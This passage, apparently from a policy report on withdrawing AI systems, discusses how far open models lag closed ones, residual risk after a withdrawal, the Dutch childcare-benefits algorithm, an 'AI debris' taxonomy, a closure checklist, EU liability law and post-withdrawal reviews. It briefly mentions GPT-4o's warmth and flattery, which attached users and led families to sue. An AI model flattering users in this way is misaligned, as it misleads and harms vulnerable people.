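Lyptus Research separately estimated that open models lag by about 5.7 months in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Most of these estimates are shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues gave. Open models seem to take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, so a regulator worried about hacking should not rely on an index of general ability.

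The lag also changes from day to day. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing until a better open model is released, when it may shrink suddenly.

The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so a withdrawal gains roughly the lag minus the model's age. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 when it was only three days old, so a permanent withdrawal would have gained almost the full lag. With a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would have arrived between October 2026 and January 2027. On Raschka's measure of general ability, one had arrived by 4 November, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that scored higher than Fable 5.

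To estimate the risk that remains after a withdrawal, a regulator has to compare substitutes on the quality that causes the harm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its release. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o's November 2024 version scored 129, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, scored 133. An open substitute for GPT-4o's general abilities had therefore been available for over a year. But the index does not measure warmth or flattery, which mattered to users attached to the model and to the families who sued.

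A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If defenders don't make those repairs, a withdrawal only postpones the harm.

### Harm that persists in institutions

Removing a system does not reverse the decisions people made with it. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and the algorithm treated nationality as a sign of risk. According to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, which drove some into bankruptcy.

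The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, two years after the risk scoring had ended, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong also cites Amnesty International's figure that the authorities removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. He treats the removals as a consequence of the families' financial trouble, but we can't tell from the number alone how many would have happened anyway.

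The algorithm was only one cause of this. The parliamentary committee also criticised investigations of whole groups of parents, and rules under which a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit. Switching off the algorithm changed none of those rules and left the debts in place. In the formula, r and s hardly mattered, because the authority could have stopped every new use of the system and still owed thousands of families money.

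Frimpong calls what remains "AI debris" and sorts it into six kinds. For each he gives a question that an auditor could try to answer from records or interviews:

| Kind of debris | What persists | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Distrust of the institution | Do outsiders remain sceptical, even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | Can the institution name the person responsible today? |
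| Capability | Lost skill among staff | Could staff do the job competently without the system? |
| Data | False or biased labels in records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Equity | Harm to particular people | Are identifiable people still suffering from past decisions? |

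Data debris can also spread to new products. If an agency trains its next model on records in which the old one labelled people as suspicious, the new model may learn the same bias without using any of the old weights. Deleting a model, as the FTC ordered Everalbum to do, would not correct such records.

Frimpong's other example is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of mostly male hires, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, but recruiters had already seen its recommendations and may have continued to judge applicants in some of the same ways. Frimpong says this is inference, because no independent account shows how Amazon hired people afterwards. The case makes his theory plausible but does not confirm it.

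### A checklist for closing a system

Frimpong proposes a procedure with 13 steps, numbered from 0, each of which should leave documents that an auditor can check:

0. Define what triggers the withdrawal and who authorises it.
1. Preserve the system's outputs and the decisions people based on them.
2. Record what the system was for and how people actually used it.
3. Review incidents and near misses.
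4. Check whether the system contaminated the institution's data.
5. Look for routines that still depend on it.
6. Assess whether staff have lost skills.
7. Assess lost trust and continuing unfairness.
8. Give affected people a way to challenge past decisions and obtain redress.
9. Name the person responsible for the remaining risk.
10. Carry out the repairs.
11. Tell the public what failed and what has changed.
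12. Keep the lessons and apply them to future purchases and audits.

The order of the steps matters because an organisation that deletes its logs at step 1 can't identify the people who deserve redress at step 8. The procedure suits a benefits office or a bank better than the publisher of an open-weight model, which never sees the decisions other people make with its product. A publisher could still complete some steps, such as naming a responsible person and announcing what went wrong.

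The checklist's weak point is that companies have little motive to follow it. Frimpong acknowledges that a company that did so would produce the evidence most likely to be used against it in court, while competitors who stayed silent would avoid that risk. He therefore expects that mainly organisations with little to hide would adopt it voluntarily. He proposes that regulators or large customers require the procedure, and that the law protect people who report failures honestly, as it does in aviation. This protection should cover the report but not what the company owes its victims, or it would undermine the redress that the checklist calls for.

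### Duties that survive the product

A company still has legal duties after it withdraws a product. Courts can hear claims about harm the product did while it was available, and a company facing a lawsuit must normally preserve relevant evidence. European privacy law lets people request their personal data or have it deleted for as long as the company holds it. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after they place such a system on the market. A provider that withdraws a system after two years would have to keep the documentation for another eight.

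The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or destroyed personal data.

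Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that shut down its chatbot in 2028 could therefore still face new claims in the 2030s. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

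The Directive also covers some defects that arise after the sale. A manufacturer can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a security update, while the product remains within its control. This rule suits hosted models well but is harder to apply to published weights, although the publisher may still be liable for a defect that was there at release. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers will probably argue over whether that exemption protects a large company that gives away a model to promote its other business.

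Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or similar safety measure. This gives victims useful evidence, but it may make a company slower to admit that it withdrew something for safety reasons. Frimpong found the same conflict of motives in his checklist. The Directive would have done little for most of the Dutch families, because it does not compensate purely financial losses or discrimination. They had to rely on a political inquiry and a special compensation scheme.

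### What a post-withdrawal review should record

A review should let somebody outside the company repeat the estimate and see whether it was right. It would need to record at least:

- what the company withdrew, when, and which versions or channels stayed open
- the amount of harmful use before the withdrawal, and how the company counted it
- a low and a high estimate of k, s and r, with the evidence for each
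- which substitutes the reviewers tested, on which harmful tasks, and at what cost
- copies, derived models and data that survive, and who holds them
- what legitimate users lost and what help they received
- how many people the product harmed, how many have had redress, and who is responsible for the rest.

Ranges are better than single numbers because small errors can matter. For a hosted model with s between 0.3 and 0.7 and r between 0.4 and 0.9, the remaining share could be anywhere from 12% to 63%. Reporting only the middle of that range would suggest more certainty than the evidence allows. If most of the range comes from uncertainty about s, the company learns more by tracing where its users went than by testing substitutes further.

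Reviewers can also test the withdrawal directly with a red team, a group that looks for ways a plan could fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) includes retirement among seven stages of a system's life that a red team should examine. After a withdrawal, the team could ask someone with ordinary computer skills to find a copy or an equivalent product, and time the search. If the person succeeds in ten minutes, s is probably high even among casual users. If a specialist needs several days, the withdrawal is probably still stopping most impulsive misuse.

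A test of substitutes from January may be out of date by summer, because open models are three to seven months behind closed ones. Reviewers should therefore repeat the test every few months and after any major open release. They should continue to track redress for much longer, because victims in the Dutch case were still waiting for it years after the system was gone.
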